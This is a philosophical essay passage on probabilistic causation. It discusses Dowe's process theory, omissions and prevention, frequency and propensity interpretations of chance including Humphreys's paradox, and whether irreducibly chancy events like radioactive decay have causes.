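Hausman also objected that Dowe's use of forks to find the direction of causation does not explain what the direction is. People can use causes to control their effects but not the reverse, and it is unclear what open forks have to do with that.

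Koons, in *Review of Physical Causation by Phil Dowe*, found a gap in how Dowe's theory treats chance. Suppose that each of two atoms has an even chance of passing the same amount of energy to either of two others, and that each of the others receives energy from one of them. Because the amounts are equal, the exchange does not determine which atom supplied which. If the atoms meet in separate pairs, Dowe can trace their paths, but if all four meet at one place, his theory seems to have no other way to determine what caused what.

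Koons prefers to revise Mackie's theory by replacing sufficient conditions with conditions that give the effect at least a certain chance. A cause is a part of such a condition whose removal would lower the chance below that level. The comparison excludes alternatives that never happened, such as the decay to mercury. The weedkiller is not a cause of survival, because the plant's condition without it gives survival an even higher chance.

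Whether the decay to bismuth counts as a cause depends on how one divides the event into parts. It counts only if the event is just the arrival of the bismuth nucleus. If the event also includes the lead nucleus that decays, one can remove the arrival of the bismuth and keep the lead, which already gave thallium a slightly higher chance than the bismuth does.

### Omissions and preventions

Suppose a gardener goes on holiday, forgets to arrange for watering, and her plants die. No energy or momentum passes from her failure to the plants. A process theory therefore implies that the omission did not cause the deaths, whereas a probability-raising theory can count it as a cause, because plants are more likely to die if nobody waters them.

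In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe accepts that omissions are not causes. He gives the example of a rock that he did not throw through a window across the road. On a simple probabilistic theory, his not throwing it caused the window to stay intact, because it made that outcome more likely. Few people would agree, but they are more willing to say that someone who fails to report a planned terrorist attack causes it, although both are omissions. Dowe concludes that intuitions about particular examples cannot settle whether omissions are causes.

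Dowe calls the relation in such cases quasi-causation and defines it in terms of causation that might have happened. Not throwing the rock quasi-caused the window to stay intact because throwing it would have caused the window to break. An event prevents an outcome if it interacts with a process that would otherwise have caused that outcome. For example, catching a ball on its way to a window prevents the window from breaking.

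Koons considered prevention the decisive problem for Dowe's theory. Suppose a player catches a ball headed for a window and, in reaching for it, blocks a second player who would have caught it. If the first player had stayed still, the window would have survived anyway, so by Dowe's definition he did not prevent it from breaking. Dowe saw the problem and suggested that it is enough for prevention if the window would have broken had neither the catch nor some further event occurred.

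Koons replied that almost anything then becomes a preventer. A raindrop that hits the ball on its way qualifies, because the window would have broken if there had been neither a raindrop nor a catch. Dowe's later version gives only a sufficient condition for prevention, so it no longer wrongly excludes the catcher, but it does not explain what makes him a preventer.

Hausman was more sympathetic on this point. He thought that people are not firmly committed to counting omissions as causes, and that Dowe explains well why omissions seem so much like causes. In Dowe's view, both can be means to an end, evidence for what follows and grounds for holding someone responsible. They are also often hard to tell apart. Dowe classifies drowning someone by holding their head under water as quasi-causation, because it kills by keeping oxygen out, even though it seems a plain case of causing death.

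Jonathan Schaffer, who argued against Dowe in the same volume, thinks that such cases have every feature anyone could want from causation. The drowning example supports him, because a definition that excludes one of the clearest ways to kill someone is far from what people mean by "cause". Dowe can reply that he was not trying to describe what people mean by the word.

On Dowe's account, even smoking, the standard example of a probabilistic cause, might only quasi-cause heart disease. He suggests that smoke might promote the disease by blocking processes that normally act on certain cells, which allows diseased cells to flourish. Researchers can measure how much smoking raises the risk without knowing whether it causes or quasi-causes the disease.

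## What kind of probability does a cause raise?

Probabilistic theories of causation disagree about whether a cause has to raise a frequency in a group or a probability that belongs to a single case, which may be different things. Researchers who report that smoking raises the risk of heart disease are comparing how often the disease occurs among smokers and among other people. Dowe, however, meant the probability for one nucleus when he claimed that the decay of lead-210 to bismuth lowers the probability of thallium.

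People usually think of causal relations as objective, so a theory that defines them by probabilities seems to need objective probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most authors have therefore chosen either frequencies or propensities. A propensity is a physical disposition to produce an outcome with a certain strength.

### Frequencies, models and chances

For Reichenbach, the probability of lung cancer given smoking is the limiting proportion who develop it in an endless series of smokers. Salmon also used frequencies in his 1980 article. If probabilities are frequencies, a single smoker has a probability of lung cancer only in a derivative sense.

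Suppes treated a probability as a feature of a theory's model. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defends a related view and suggests that probabilities seem objective largely because people agree about which methods of prediction are correct. If so, a cause raises the probability of its effect only according to some model, and this view has the same drawback as Suppes's relativity to a framework.

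Suppes, in *Comment*, describes Good as seeking a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics and as giving intuitive judgement an essential role. Good's theory of causation is similarly mixed, because Q depends on the complete state of the world but people can only estimate it. *Causal Propensity*, his 1984 restatement, describes Q as the "propensity or tendency of F to cause E". Skyrms went further towards the subjective side and used the probabilities that a certain kind of rational agent would assign.

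Dowe's probabilities are chances, meaning objective probabilities of single events. In *Chance-lowering causes*, Dowe (2003) contrasts "Humean" theories, which he traces to Reichenbach, with theories that take chance to be a local physical feature of the world. In a Humean theory, whether one event caused another depends on a comparison of relative frequencies among events of the same kinds.

### One throw of a loaded die

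Suppose a gambler plays all evening with a fair die, except for one throw, when he swaps in a die he has loaded. He throws a six and drops the loaded die into a river. Whether the swap helped to cause the six seems to depend on how he loaded the die. The swap raised the chance of a six from 1/6 if the loading made it 1/4, but lowered it if the loading favoured a one and made the chance of a six 1/20.

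Frequencies don't distinguish these two cases, because none of them describes this particular die. The gambler threw the loaded die once and got a six, so the frequency of sixes with that die is 1 whichever way he loaded it. The frequency among all the throws that evening is about 1/6. The frequency among all throws of loaded dice everywhere is an average over dice loaded in many different ways.

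For single cases, Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of events that has reliable statistics. This is sensible for someone placing a bet, but it makes the probability depend on which statistics people happen to have collected, and what caused the six doesn't depend on that.

A defender of frequencies can say that the relevant probability is the frequency that would result if someone threw the same die many times. That gives the right answer, but the claim is about throws that never took place, and it is true because of how the die's weight is distributed.

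*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues instead that a frequency interpretation dissolves the problem of single cases. It points out that physicists can assign a probability to a property of one quantum system only if they can measure that property on a large collection of such systems. Physicists do find the number this way, but it doesn't follow that the number describes only the collection. The easiest way to find the thickness of a sheet of paper is to measure a stack of 500 and divide, and each sheet still has a thickness. Anyone who gives up single-case probabilities must also explain singular causation in another way, because this particular six would then have no probability for the swap to raise.

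### Popper's propensities

Karl Popper proposed the propensity interpretation in 1957. In one of his examples, someone makes a long series of throws with a loaded die, except for two or three throws with a fair one, and gets a six a quarter of the time. The throws with the fair die belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, but the probability of a six on each of them is clearly 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that produce an outcome, and that a series of outcomes only displays it.

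A propensity resembles fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it, and a loaded die can have a propensity of 1/4 to land on six even if nobody throws it. But a fragile glass breaks whenever someone hits it hard enough, while the die lands on six only some of the time. Popper was thinking mainly of quantum events, such as the decay of one particular atom.

Later authors disagree about what has the propensity. Popper at first assigned it to the whole experimental arrangement. Del Santo and Gisin (2023), in *Potentiality realism*, assign it to the physical system alone, a property the system has whether or not anyone measures it. They add that a single outcome shows only that its propensity was not zero.

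The idea appeals to anyone who thinks that a cause need not be sufficient for its effect, because a propensity already seems to be a kind of cause. Unlike a frequency, which is a record of what happened, a propensity is supposed to help bring it about. Del Santo and Gisin quote the physicist Leslie Ballentine, who describes a propensity as "a degree of causality that is weaker than determinism". A sufficient cause would then produce its effect with a propensity of 1, and other causes with propensities below 1.

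Suppes (1987), in *Some Further Remarks on Propensity*, also liked that propensities give a causal view of probability. But if a propensity points from cause to effect, it is not obvious that it can satisfy the ordinary rules of probability, which also give the probability of the cause given the effect.

### Humphreys's photon

Paul Humphreys turned this doubt into a proof in 1985. In his example, a source may send a photon to a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Nothing determines what a particular photon will do. Let I be the event that the photon reaches the mirror and T the later event that it passes through. Before either event, the set-up has these propensities:

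P(I) = q, where q is more than 0 and less than 1

P(T|I) = p, where p is more than 0

P(T|not-I) = 0

The last line holds because a photon cannot pass through a mirror that it never reaches. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, then gives the probability that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through:

P(I|T) = P(T|I)P(I) / [P(T|I)P(I) + P(T|not-I)P(not-I)]

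P(I|T) = pq / (pq + 0) = 1

Humphreys adds one principle about propensities, that a later event makes no difference to the propensity of an earlier one. Whether the photon passes through the mirror cannot affect its tendency to get there, so

P(I|T) = P(I|not-T) = P(I) = q

Since q is less than 1, the two results contradict each other. If p and q are both 1/2, Bayes's theorem gives P(I|T) = 1, while the principle gives 1/2.

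The contradiction also appears without Bayes's theorem. The probability that the photon both reaches the mirror and passes through is P(T|I) × P(I), or 1/4. It should also equal P(I|T) × P(T). But the principle sets P(I|T) at 1/2, and P(T) is 1/4 because a photon must reach the mirror to pass through it, so this product is 1/8.

Frequencies raise no such difficulty. If the source operates 100 times, about 50 photons reach the mirror and about 25 of those pass through. All 25 had reached the mirror, so the frequency of I among the cases of T is 1. This does not imply that passing through the mirror made the photons reach it. The contradiction arises only if P(I|T) is taken to measure a tendency that T gives to I.

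Humphreys's result does not depend on the details of photons and mirrors. As Del Santo and Gisin show, if an effect E cannot influence its cause C, so that P(C|E) = P(C), Bayes's theorem implies that P(E|C) = P(E). No cause could then change the probability of its effect. The same symmetry made lung cancer raise the probability of smoking. The simple probabilistic theory could solve that problem by stipulating that causes come first, but someone who identifies conditional probabilities with causal tendencies cannot, because P(C|E) would then be a tendency of the effect to produce its cause. Ballentine called Humphreys's result a theorem rather than a paradox.

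### Giving up the identity

Humphreys concluded that conditional propensities are not standard probabilities, and that standard probability theory is therefore not a universal theory of chance. Several authors, including Ballentine and Gisin, have proposed rules for propensities that do not allow inversion. Donald Gillies compared such a system to non-Euclidean geometry, which drops one of Euclid's postulates and keeps most of the rest. These rules can't differ too much from the standard ones, because a propensity of 1/4 still has to produce a frequency close to 1/4 in a long series of trials.

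In 1987 Suppes accepted Humphreys's argument but not the conclusion that it exposed a fault in probability theory. He had never supposed that propensities had the properties of probabilities, and saw no reason why they should. A single molecule has no temperature, but physicists can represent the temperature of a gas by the behaviour of its molecules. Similarly, Suppes wanted to prove, for each kind of phenomenon, how probabilities arise from ingredients that are not probabilities. For a tossed coin, the ingredients are the laws of mechanics, the coin's symmetry and a spread of starting speeds and rates of spin.

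Suppes's answer seems right about coins, where the ingredients are well known. It is less informative about the photon, for which quantum mechanics gives a probability but no familiar mechanism behind it.

Giving up inverse probabilities would also affect the theories of causation. Good derived his measure Q by asking how strongly the absence of a fire would count as evidence against a match having been dropped, which is a question about an inverse probability. If the probabilities in Q are propensities without inverses, this derivation fails, but his final formula still works because it contains only the probabilities of no fire with the match and without it.

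### Propensities of the whole earlier state

David Miller, a follower of Popper, thought that the paradox comes from misreading the words "given that". On his reading, P(I|T) is the propensity of the world, at the start, to develop into one where the photon reaches the mirror, given that it develops into one where the photon passes through. We suppose only that the photon will pass through, not that it already has. McCurdy defended a similar interpretation in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996). The set-up can produce a transmitted photon only by producing one that reaches the mirror, so P(I|T) is 1, as Bayes's theorem requires, without anything acting backwards in time.

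Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, calls this the co-production interpretation and distinguishes it from three others. A propensity might instead evolve as events happen, in which case later events come too late to affect it. Conditioning on T might move the assessment forward to the time of T, when the photon either has or hasn't reached the mirror. Or P(I|T) might measure how much T influences I, which is not at all. With p and q both 1/2, the interpretations give these values for the probability that the photon reached the mirror:

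| | Given that it passes through | Given that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's theorem | 1 | 1/3 |
| Co-production, as Miller and McCurdy understand it | 1 | 1/3 |
| Propensity that evolves with events | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Propensity at the time of the later event | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Degree of causal influence | 0 | 0 |

Only co-production agrees with Bayes's theorem in both columns, but Humphreys thinks it fails too. McCurdy defended it by appealing to causal factors in the set-up that influence both events. Humphreys replies with the example of a radioactive source surrounded by an unreliable detector. Whether the source emits an alpha particle is a matter of irreducible chance, so no earlier factor in the source ensures that a particle which will be detected is emitted. He concludes that detection leaves the propensity for emission unchanged.

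This example is a stronger objection to McCurdy's explanation than to his number. The detector cannot register a particle that the source never emitted. Every way the set-up can produce a detection therefore also produces an emission, so the ratio P(emission and detection)/P(detection) is 1 even if nothing made the emission inevitable.

Humphreys's other objection is stronger. On the co-production interpretation, P(T|I) is a ratio between two propensities of the starting state. It does not measure how reaching the mirror affects the photon's chance of being transmitted. Miller and McCurdy therefore keep the rules of probability but can no longer treat a conditional propensity as the strength of a causal connection.

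A defender could recover something like it by comparing the state of the world at two times. The photon's propensity to pass through the mirror is 1/4 before it reaches the mirror and 1/2 once it arrives. Both propensities are unconditional, so there is no conditional propensity to invert. But this is Eells's method of following a probability over time, and it implies that lead-210's decay to bismuth did not cause the thallium to form.

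### Long-run propensities

Gillies avoids the paradox by assigning propensities to repeatable conditions. In *Varieties of propensity*, he treats a propensity as a disposition to produce certain frequencies when the conditions recur many times, in contrast to theories about single cases. He applies this account to an example by John Earman and Salmon. One machine makes 800 frisbees a day, of which 1 per cent are defective, and another makes 200, of which 2 per cent are. The first machine makes 8 defective frisbees a day and the second makes 4, so a defective frisbee has a probability of 2/3 of having come from the first.

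The probability that a defective frisbee came from the first machine makes no sense as a tendency of that frisbee, because a frisbee has no disposition to have been made anywhere. For Gillies, it means that if someone picks a frisbee every day and counts only the days when the frisbee is defective, about two-thirds of those frisbees will have come from the first machine. That is true and involves no backward influence.

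Humphreys objects that Gillies has brought back the problem that propensities were meant to solve, since the probability again depends on a class of repeated cases. The gambler's throw, for example, is an instance of many repeatable conditions, such as throwing some die at that table or throwing a die with exactly that loading, and these conditions have different long-run propensities. Gillies needs a reason to choose one of them before he can say whether the swap raised the probability of the six.

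Del Santo and Gisin object on metaphysical grounds that a real propensity belonging to an endless series would have to influence events throughout the future of the universe. They think it more plausible that each event has its own propensity and that frequencies accumulate from those. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, argues that a variant of Humphreys's paradox also arises for Gillies's theory. Suppes called the dispute between single cases and long runs a red herring because he thought it concerned how to test predictions. That may be so for a statistician, but a long-run propensity and a single-case chance lead to different conclusions about what caused the six.

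### Propensities that explain chances

Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, separates propensities, chances and frequencies, which other theories combine. A propensity is a property of an object or set-up, such as a coin's fairness. It explains a chance, such as the 1/2 chance that the coin will land heads. Frequencies in repeated tosses are evidence about the chance.

He then asks how to write down the relation between a propensity and its chance. A conditional such as "if the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 1/2" will not do if it works like the conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. A bent coin would then make it true that if the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 9/10. A conditional probability runs into Humphreys's paradox. Suárez therefore attaches the propensity to the probability function as an index. The expression

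P_fair(heads) = 1/2

means that the chance of heads is 1/2 in a set-up with a fair coin. The coin's fairness is not one of the outcomes that the function covers, so it has no probability in that function and there is nothing for Bayes's theorem to invert.

Suárez adds an example with a chain of two propensities. Someone tosses a fair coin and releases radioactive material if it lands heads. The coin's fairness determines the chance of heads, and landing heads determines the chance that the material will decay in the environment within an hour. But landing heads does not determine any chance that the coin was fair.

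The photon example then involves two different probabilities. In the source's function, the probability that the photon reached the mirror given that it passed through is 1, which describes how two outcomes go together. In the function for a photon that has arrived at the mirror, the probability of passing through is 1/2, and the function assigns no probability to the arrival. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* similarly distinguishes the set-up that a propensity depends on from the outcomes that one supposes to occur. Replacing the mirror with clear glass would let every arriving photon through, but it would not make more photons arrive.

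Del Santo and Gisin note that quantum mechanics has the same structure. It gives the probability of a measurement's outcome from the system's state and the choice of measurement, neither of which is an outcome in the calculation.

This is the most convincing of the replies, and probability-raising fits it well. One compares the chance of E in two set-ups, such as the chance of a six with the loaded die and with the fair one, rather than P(E|C) with P(E|not-C). The reverse comparison does not arise. But the direction comes from the choice of what to put in the index. To put the loading there and the six among the outcomes, one must already know that the loading produces the six and not the other way round.

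### Is the explanation circular?

Defining a cause as whatever raises an effect's propensity is circular if a propensity is the strength with which causes produce effects. Richard Johns's *A Theory of Physical Probability* (2002), which Eagle reviewed in *A causal theory of chance?*, comes close to this definition of propensity by explaining chance as the degree to which an event's cause determines it. An account like Johns's needs a theory of causation that does not itself use chance.

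Gillies avoids the circle by denying that propensities are causes. In *Causality, propensity, and bayesian networks* (2002), he argues that people can infer propensities from causal claims only under restrictive conditions, which rule out defining "cause" by propensity. In his example, a defective frisbee has a long-run propensity of 2/3 to have come from the first machine, but the defect did not cause it to come from there.

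Dowe thinks causation should explain chance, not the other way around. He can therefore use causes to account for propensities, as long as he defines causes by processes and conserved quantities. His combined account assigns separate chances to separate paths, and it would lose this advantage if those chances were themselves causal tendencies.

Suppes did not try to define "cause" or "propensity" in general. He thought both were informal words for many different things that scientists describe more exactly in particular theories, and he expected no deep general account of propensities, just as he expected none of physical properties. He did think a good general theory of probabilistic causality was possible, though not one that captured every detail of causes in different sciences.

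Another way to avoid circularity is to define causes as raising the chances found in physics. Quantum mechanics gives the chance that a radium atom will decay within a year, and physicists can test it by counting decays, without needing a definition of "cause". But these chances show only how likely one event is given another, and the given event can be the later one, as in the photon example. The theory therefore still needs time order, forks or physical processes to identify which event is the cause.

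### Chance without determinism, and with it

Hugh Mellor and Suppes disagreed about whether a propensity, understood as a tendency that falls short of necessity, requires an undetermined world. Mellor wrote that if propensities are ever displayed, "determinism is false". Suppes rejected this with a problem from astronomy, in which a light body moves under the gravity of two heavier ones. The laws are deterministic and the bodies never collide, yet with suitable starting conditions the motion can generate any random sequence. Suppes concluded that propensity and determinism do not conflict.

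His example shows that deterministic systems can produce outcomes that look random, but it does not provide the single-case chances that Dowe needs. If the laws and the exact motion of the gambler's hand determined how the die would land, the chance of a six was 1 when he let go. The 1/4 describes throws of that die in general, ignoring the details of the hand's motion. If chances are relative to a level of description, as Glynn proposes, the 1/4 is still an objective chance at the level of dice, although the chance at the level of particles is 1. But as Suárez points out, it is not always clear what the levels are or how to order them.

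Sen and Del Santo (2026), in *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism*, suggest that even a thrown die may have an open outcome. They assume that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so a particle's position cannot have infinitely many exact decimal places. The digits not yet settled have propensities to take one value or another, and in chaotic systems these tiny uncertainties grow until several different futures are possible. The theory is empirically equivalent to classical physics, so no experiment can decide between them, and the case for it depends on the assumption about information.

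The same paper presents propensities as a generalisation of the principle that nothing happens without a reason, the principle of sufficient reason, which Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made famous. Sen and Del Santo keep the claim that every event has a causal ground but drop the requirement that the ground must guarantee the event. In their example, a very hot day gives someone a propensity to drink a glass of cold water, but the drinking gives the day no propensity to be hot. They therefore agree with Humphreys that propensities are not ordinary conditional probabilities.

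Under this weaker principle, every event has a cause, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The principle also gives up part of what Leibniz wanted, a reason why things are so and not otherwise. An atom with a propensity of 1/2 to decay within an hour has that propensity whether or not it decays. The propensity explains why decay was possible and how strongly the atom tended towards it, but not why this atom decayed and a similar one beside it did not. Sen and Del Santo say it remains unresolved how one of several possible outcomes becomes actual, if there is any mechanism at all.

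## Does an event left to irreducible chance have a cause?

A propensity does not explain why one atom decayed and a similar one did not. It is easier to believe that the decay therefore had no cause if nothing disturbed the atom than if a particle had just struck it.

### Spontaneous and forced decay

A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so its chance of decaying in any one year is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance stays the same however old the nucleus is. As physicists usually present quantum mechanics, nothing in or around the nucleus determines when it will decay.

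Someone who thinks that every cause is sufficient for its effect can accept this by saying that the decay has no cause, since the claim that all causes are sufficient does not imply that every event has a cause. Mellor pointed this out in *The Facts of Causation*, but he also described a harder case, which he called forced decay. Suppose that an undisturbed atom has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ of decaying within a certain period, and that bombarding its nucleus with a subatomic particle raises the chance to 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Someone bombards the atom, and it decays.

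It seems obvious that the bombardment caused the atom to decay, but it was not sufficient, since about one bombarded atom in ten billion survives the period. Anyone who requires causes to be sufficient must say that this decay had no cause either, although the bombardment made it ten billion times more likely.

### Causes that can fail

Elizabeth Anscombe had already argued in "Causality and Determination" (1971, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's *Causation*, 1993) that causing something is different from making it inevitable. She observed that philosophers who disagree about most things assume that if an effect occurs in one case and not in another that seems just like it, there must be some further difference. She saw no general reason to believe this. A person who catches a disease after a single contact with someone who has it knows where it came from, although no doctor could have said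 beforehand whether the contact would lead to illness.

Anscombe held that an effect comes from its cause, as a child comes from its parents, and that it does not follow that the cause had to produce it. She called a cause non-necessitating if it can fail to produce its effect even when nothing interferes. Her example, from the physicist Richard Feynman, is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter near radioactive material. The bomb explodes if the counter reaches a certain reading, which it may or may not do. If the bomb does explode, nobody will doubt what caused it to.

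Fred Dretske and Aaron Snyder published a similar case in 1972, which Lauwers (1978) quotes in *A Reexamination of Causal Irregularity*. A box contains a device that ends up at random in one of a hundred equally probable states. A loaded revolver, attached to the box and pointing at a cat, fires only if the device ends in state 17. Someone switches the box on, the device ends in state 17, and the cat dies. The cat's owner would almost certainly say that whoever switched on the box killed the cat, even though switching it on again would usually leave a cat unharmed.

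In both examples the random step comes early and the later steps are reliable. State 17 is enough to fire the revolver, so someone who holds that causes must be sufficient for their effects could say that state 17 caused the cat's death and that nothing caused state 17. But then the person who set up the revolver and switched on the box did not cause the death. By the same reasoning, anyone could escape responsibility for a result by putting a random step between it and their action.

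Anscombe also thought that the emission of particles has a cause, because it happens only where there is radioactive material. This is less convincing than her claim about the bomb. An atom has to exist to decay, and that seems more a point of logic than a cause. Whatever produced the atom is a better candidate, as when a lead-210 nucleus turns into the bismuth that later decays. But that earlier event explains only why there was an atom that could decay, since nothing prompted the atom to decay when it did.

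### Mackie's machines

Mackie's early account treated a cause as part of a sufficient condition. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), he imagined chocolate machines to test whether people require causes to be sufficient. One gives out a bar only if someone inserts a coin, but sometimes, purely by chance, it takes the coin and gives out nothing. Another always gives out a bar when someone inserts a coin, but occasionally it gives one out without a coin, again by chance.

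Mackie thought that if someone puts a coin in the unreliable machine and gets a bar, the coin caused the bar to appear, because without the coin there would have been no bar, even though the coin was not sufficient. With the over-generous machine, nobody can tell whether the coin caused the bar, because the bar might have come out anyway. He therefore required a cause to be "necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to" its effect, as Ennis quotes from his book in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*.

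The bombarded atom combines the faults of both machines:

| | Chance of the effect with the cause | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the box, then the cat's death | 0.01 | 0 |
| Coin in the unreliable machine | below 1 | 0 |
| Coin in the over-generous machine | 1 | above 0 |
| Bombardment, then decay | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

By Mackie's rule, switching on the box caused the cat's death. The rule does not clearly settle whether the bombardment was a cause, because the atom might have decayed without it. So the examples in the top two rows show that a cause need not be sufficient for its effect, but not how to treat an effect that could also have happened by itself.

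In his postscripts to "Causation" (1986), Lewis deals with this by comparing chances. His test of dependence requires that the chance of the effect be many times smaller without the cause, so a drop from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent counts as much as a drop from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. By this test, both the bombardment and switching on the box are causes.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Lewis considers an objection. Suppose a cause gave an effect an 88 per cent chance of happening, and the effect would otherwise have had a 3 per cent chance. Some philosophers would say that the cause probably brought about the effect, but that there is a 3 per cent probability that the effect would have happened anyway, in which case the supposed cause did nothing.

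Lewis replied that the objection assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened without the cause. The laws of nature and earlier events do not settle this, because by hypothesis they leave only a 3 per cent chance. Later events do not settle it either, since what happened after the cause does not show what would have happened without it. The fact would have to be something beyond the laws, history and the chances, and Lewis saw no good reason to believe in it.

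If Lewis is right, and if lung cancer were a matter of irreducible chance, we would still expect about two of the 200 smokers to have developed cancer without smoking, but there would be no fact about which two. Since smoking raised the chance tenfold, Lewis would count it as a cause of all 20 cases. Anyone who thinks that some of the 20 would have had cancer anyway will find this hard to accept, but they are assuming that there is a fact about who would have developed cancer without smoking, which Lewis rejects.

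### Why did the atom decay rather than not?

A critic can accept all the examples and still object that they misidentify what the cause brings about. Suppose two atoms of the same kind undergo the same bombardment and have the same chance of decaying, but only one decays. The bombardment happened to both, so it cannot explain why only one decayed, and since the chance is irreducible, nothing else can either. On this view, the bombardment causes an atom to have a high chance of decaying, but nothing causes the decay.

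If quantum chances are everywhere, this objection rules out causes for far more than radioactive decay. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gives the example of a light that goes out when someone opens the only circuit that supplies it. In principle, enough nearby atoms could have emitted electrons at the right moment to keep it glowing, so opening the circuit only gives the light an extremely high chance of going out. If fixing a chance never amounts to causing an outcome, opening the circuit did not cause the light to go out, and very few events cause anything.

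The critic might make an exception for chances close to 1, but it is hard to say where the exception should begin. Lewis imagines a bomb connected to a randomising device with an adjustable probability. Turning the probability down makes it less likely that the person who connected the bomb will cause an explosion. If improbable events could not have causes, then below some setting that person could not cause an explosion, and we could safely reassure them of this. Nobody would accept the reassurance, because the bomb could still go off.

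The objection is stronger when it concerns explanation. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, argues that people ask why something happened when, for all else they know, it might not have. A sufficient cause removes that possibility, and a cause that makes the event probable reduces it. On this account, the bombardment explains a forced decay almost perfectly. But a chance below one half, such as a smoker's 10 per cent chance of lung cancer, does not explain the event well.

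Mellor was answering Salmon and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought improbable events are just as explicable as probable ones. Jeffrey said that if a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row, we know all there is to know about why once we know that the process is random and what its probabilities are. He accepted that the explanation would have been the same if the coin had landed differently. Mellor thought this disqualified it, because nothing can explain an event if it would have explained the opposite equally well. By Jeffrey's standard, smoking explains why some smokers stay healthy as well as why others fall ill. Mellor preferred to say that the coin's fairness explains why the ten tosses were not all heads, since the chance of avoiding ten heads was 1,023 in 1,024, but not why they were all tails.

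Being able to explain either outcome is sometimes harmless. Papineau (1985) notes that someone might explain a patient's recovery by one feature of the case, and could have explained a failure to recover by another, such as the patient's age. Requiring an explanation to include every relevant feature solves this problem. It does not help with the atom, because the atom's description already includes every relevant feature and still fits both outcomes.

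Railton denied that anything is missing. His explanation of a single uranium-238 decay has three parts. The first derives a law from quantum mechanics. The particle that the nucleus emits has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier that surrounds the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. Classical physics forbids the particle to escape, but quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of being found outside. From this chance follows a law about every uranium-238 nucleus free from outside radiation, namely that its probability of decaying within a time t is

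1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is a constant, the chance of decay per unit of time. The second part applies the law to the nucleus in question. The third adds that the nucleus did in fact decay.

This does not show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. Railton regarded that as a merit, since neither is true. Asking for a sufficient reason as well means asking for "chances without chance". He also gave the example of a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. If only probable outcomes had explanations, we could explain a red result but not a black one, although the same process produces both. We also could not explain why the wheel came to rest at any particular stop, even though it has to come to rest at one of them.

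Mellor could reply that the third part of Railton's explanation only repeats the fact to be explained, and that the other two parts would have been the same if the nucleus had not decayed. That seems correct. Railton's account fails Mellor's test, so anyone who accepts the account has to reject the test.

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* shows how to concede part of the point. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Someone who asks "Why did it happen?" wants any such information, but someone who asks "Why did it happen rather than something else?" wants only causes that would have been absent if the other thing had happened. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because a university in Melbourne invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, which has them too.

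An atom's causal history up to the moment of decay is the same as it would have been if the atom had survived, so nothing explains why it decayed rather than survived. Its history still explains why it decayed. Lewis applied this distinction to all chances, however high, so it holds even when bombardment makes an atom's decay nearly certain. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, presents the distinction as Lewis's way out of a dilemma. Without it, we would have to give up many ordinary explanations of large-scale events or change our idea of what chance is.

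Salmon traced such disagreements to different conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, which he attributes to Mellor, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen in the circumstances. On the ontic conception, which Salmon favoured, it means showing how the event fits into the patterns and processes of the world. An irreducibly random decay can have an ontic explanation but not a complete modal one. The critic is therefore right that nothing explains the difference between the two bombarded atoms. But the bombardment may still have caused the decay that occurred, just as a contagious person can infect one contact and not another.

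### What "irreducible" assumes

Railton's explanation is true only if nothing hidden settles when a nucleus decays. He illustrated this by supposing that uranium-238 nuclei come in two unrecognised types with different chances of decaying. His law would still predict the behaviour of large samples accurately, but it would be false of every nucleus, so the explanation would fail. He thought that mathematical results against hidden factors put the burden of proof on anyone who calls chance an illusion. But those results exclude only certain kinds of hidden factor, and they do not exclude the particle positions in Bohm's theory.

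Chance is irreducible in some versions of quantum mechanics but not in others. In collapse theories, it is part of the basic laws. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the best-known collapse theory in 1986. In their theory, the wave that describes a particle usually spreads out smoothly, but at random moments it collapses to a small region. This happens to a single particle about once in 300 million years. An object with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second, which is why a Geiger counter always shows a definite reading. The theory gives only the chance of a collapse at a given time and place.

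In Bohm's theory, a particle's exact starting position, its surroundings and the wave that guides it together determine when it escapes from a uranium nucleus. In the simplest models, which treat motion along a single line, particles that start nearer the outer edge of the nucleus leave first. Nobody can learn the starting positions precisely enough to predict when a nucleus will decay. If the starting positions have the distribution given by the wave, the proportion of nuclei that decay in a year is exactly what ordinary quantum mechanics gives.

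In the many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave never collapses and particles have no positions in addition to it. Every possible outcome therefore occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The whole state develops deterministically, and the question "Why did the atom decay rather than not?" rests on a false assumption, because the atom decays in some branches and not in others.

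Experiments can in principle distinguish collapse theories from the others, since a random collapse would slightly disturb matter in ways that ordinary quantum mechanics does not predict.

### Raising a chance in a deterministic world

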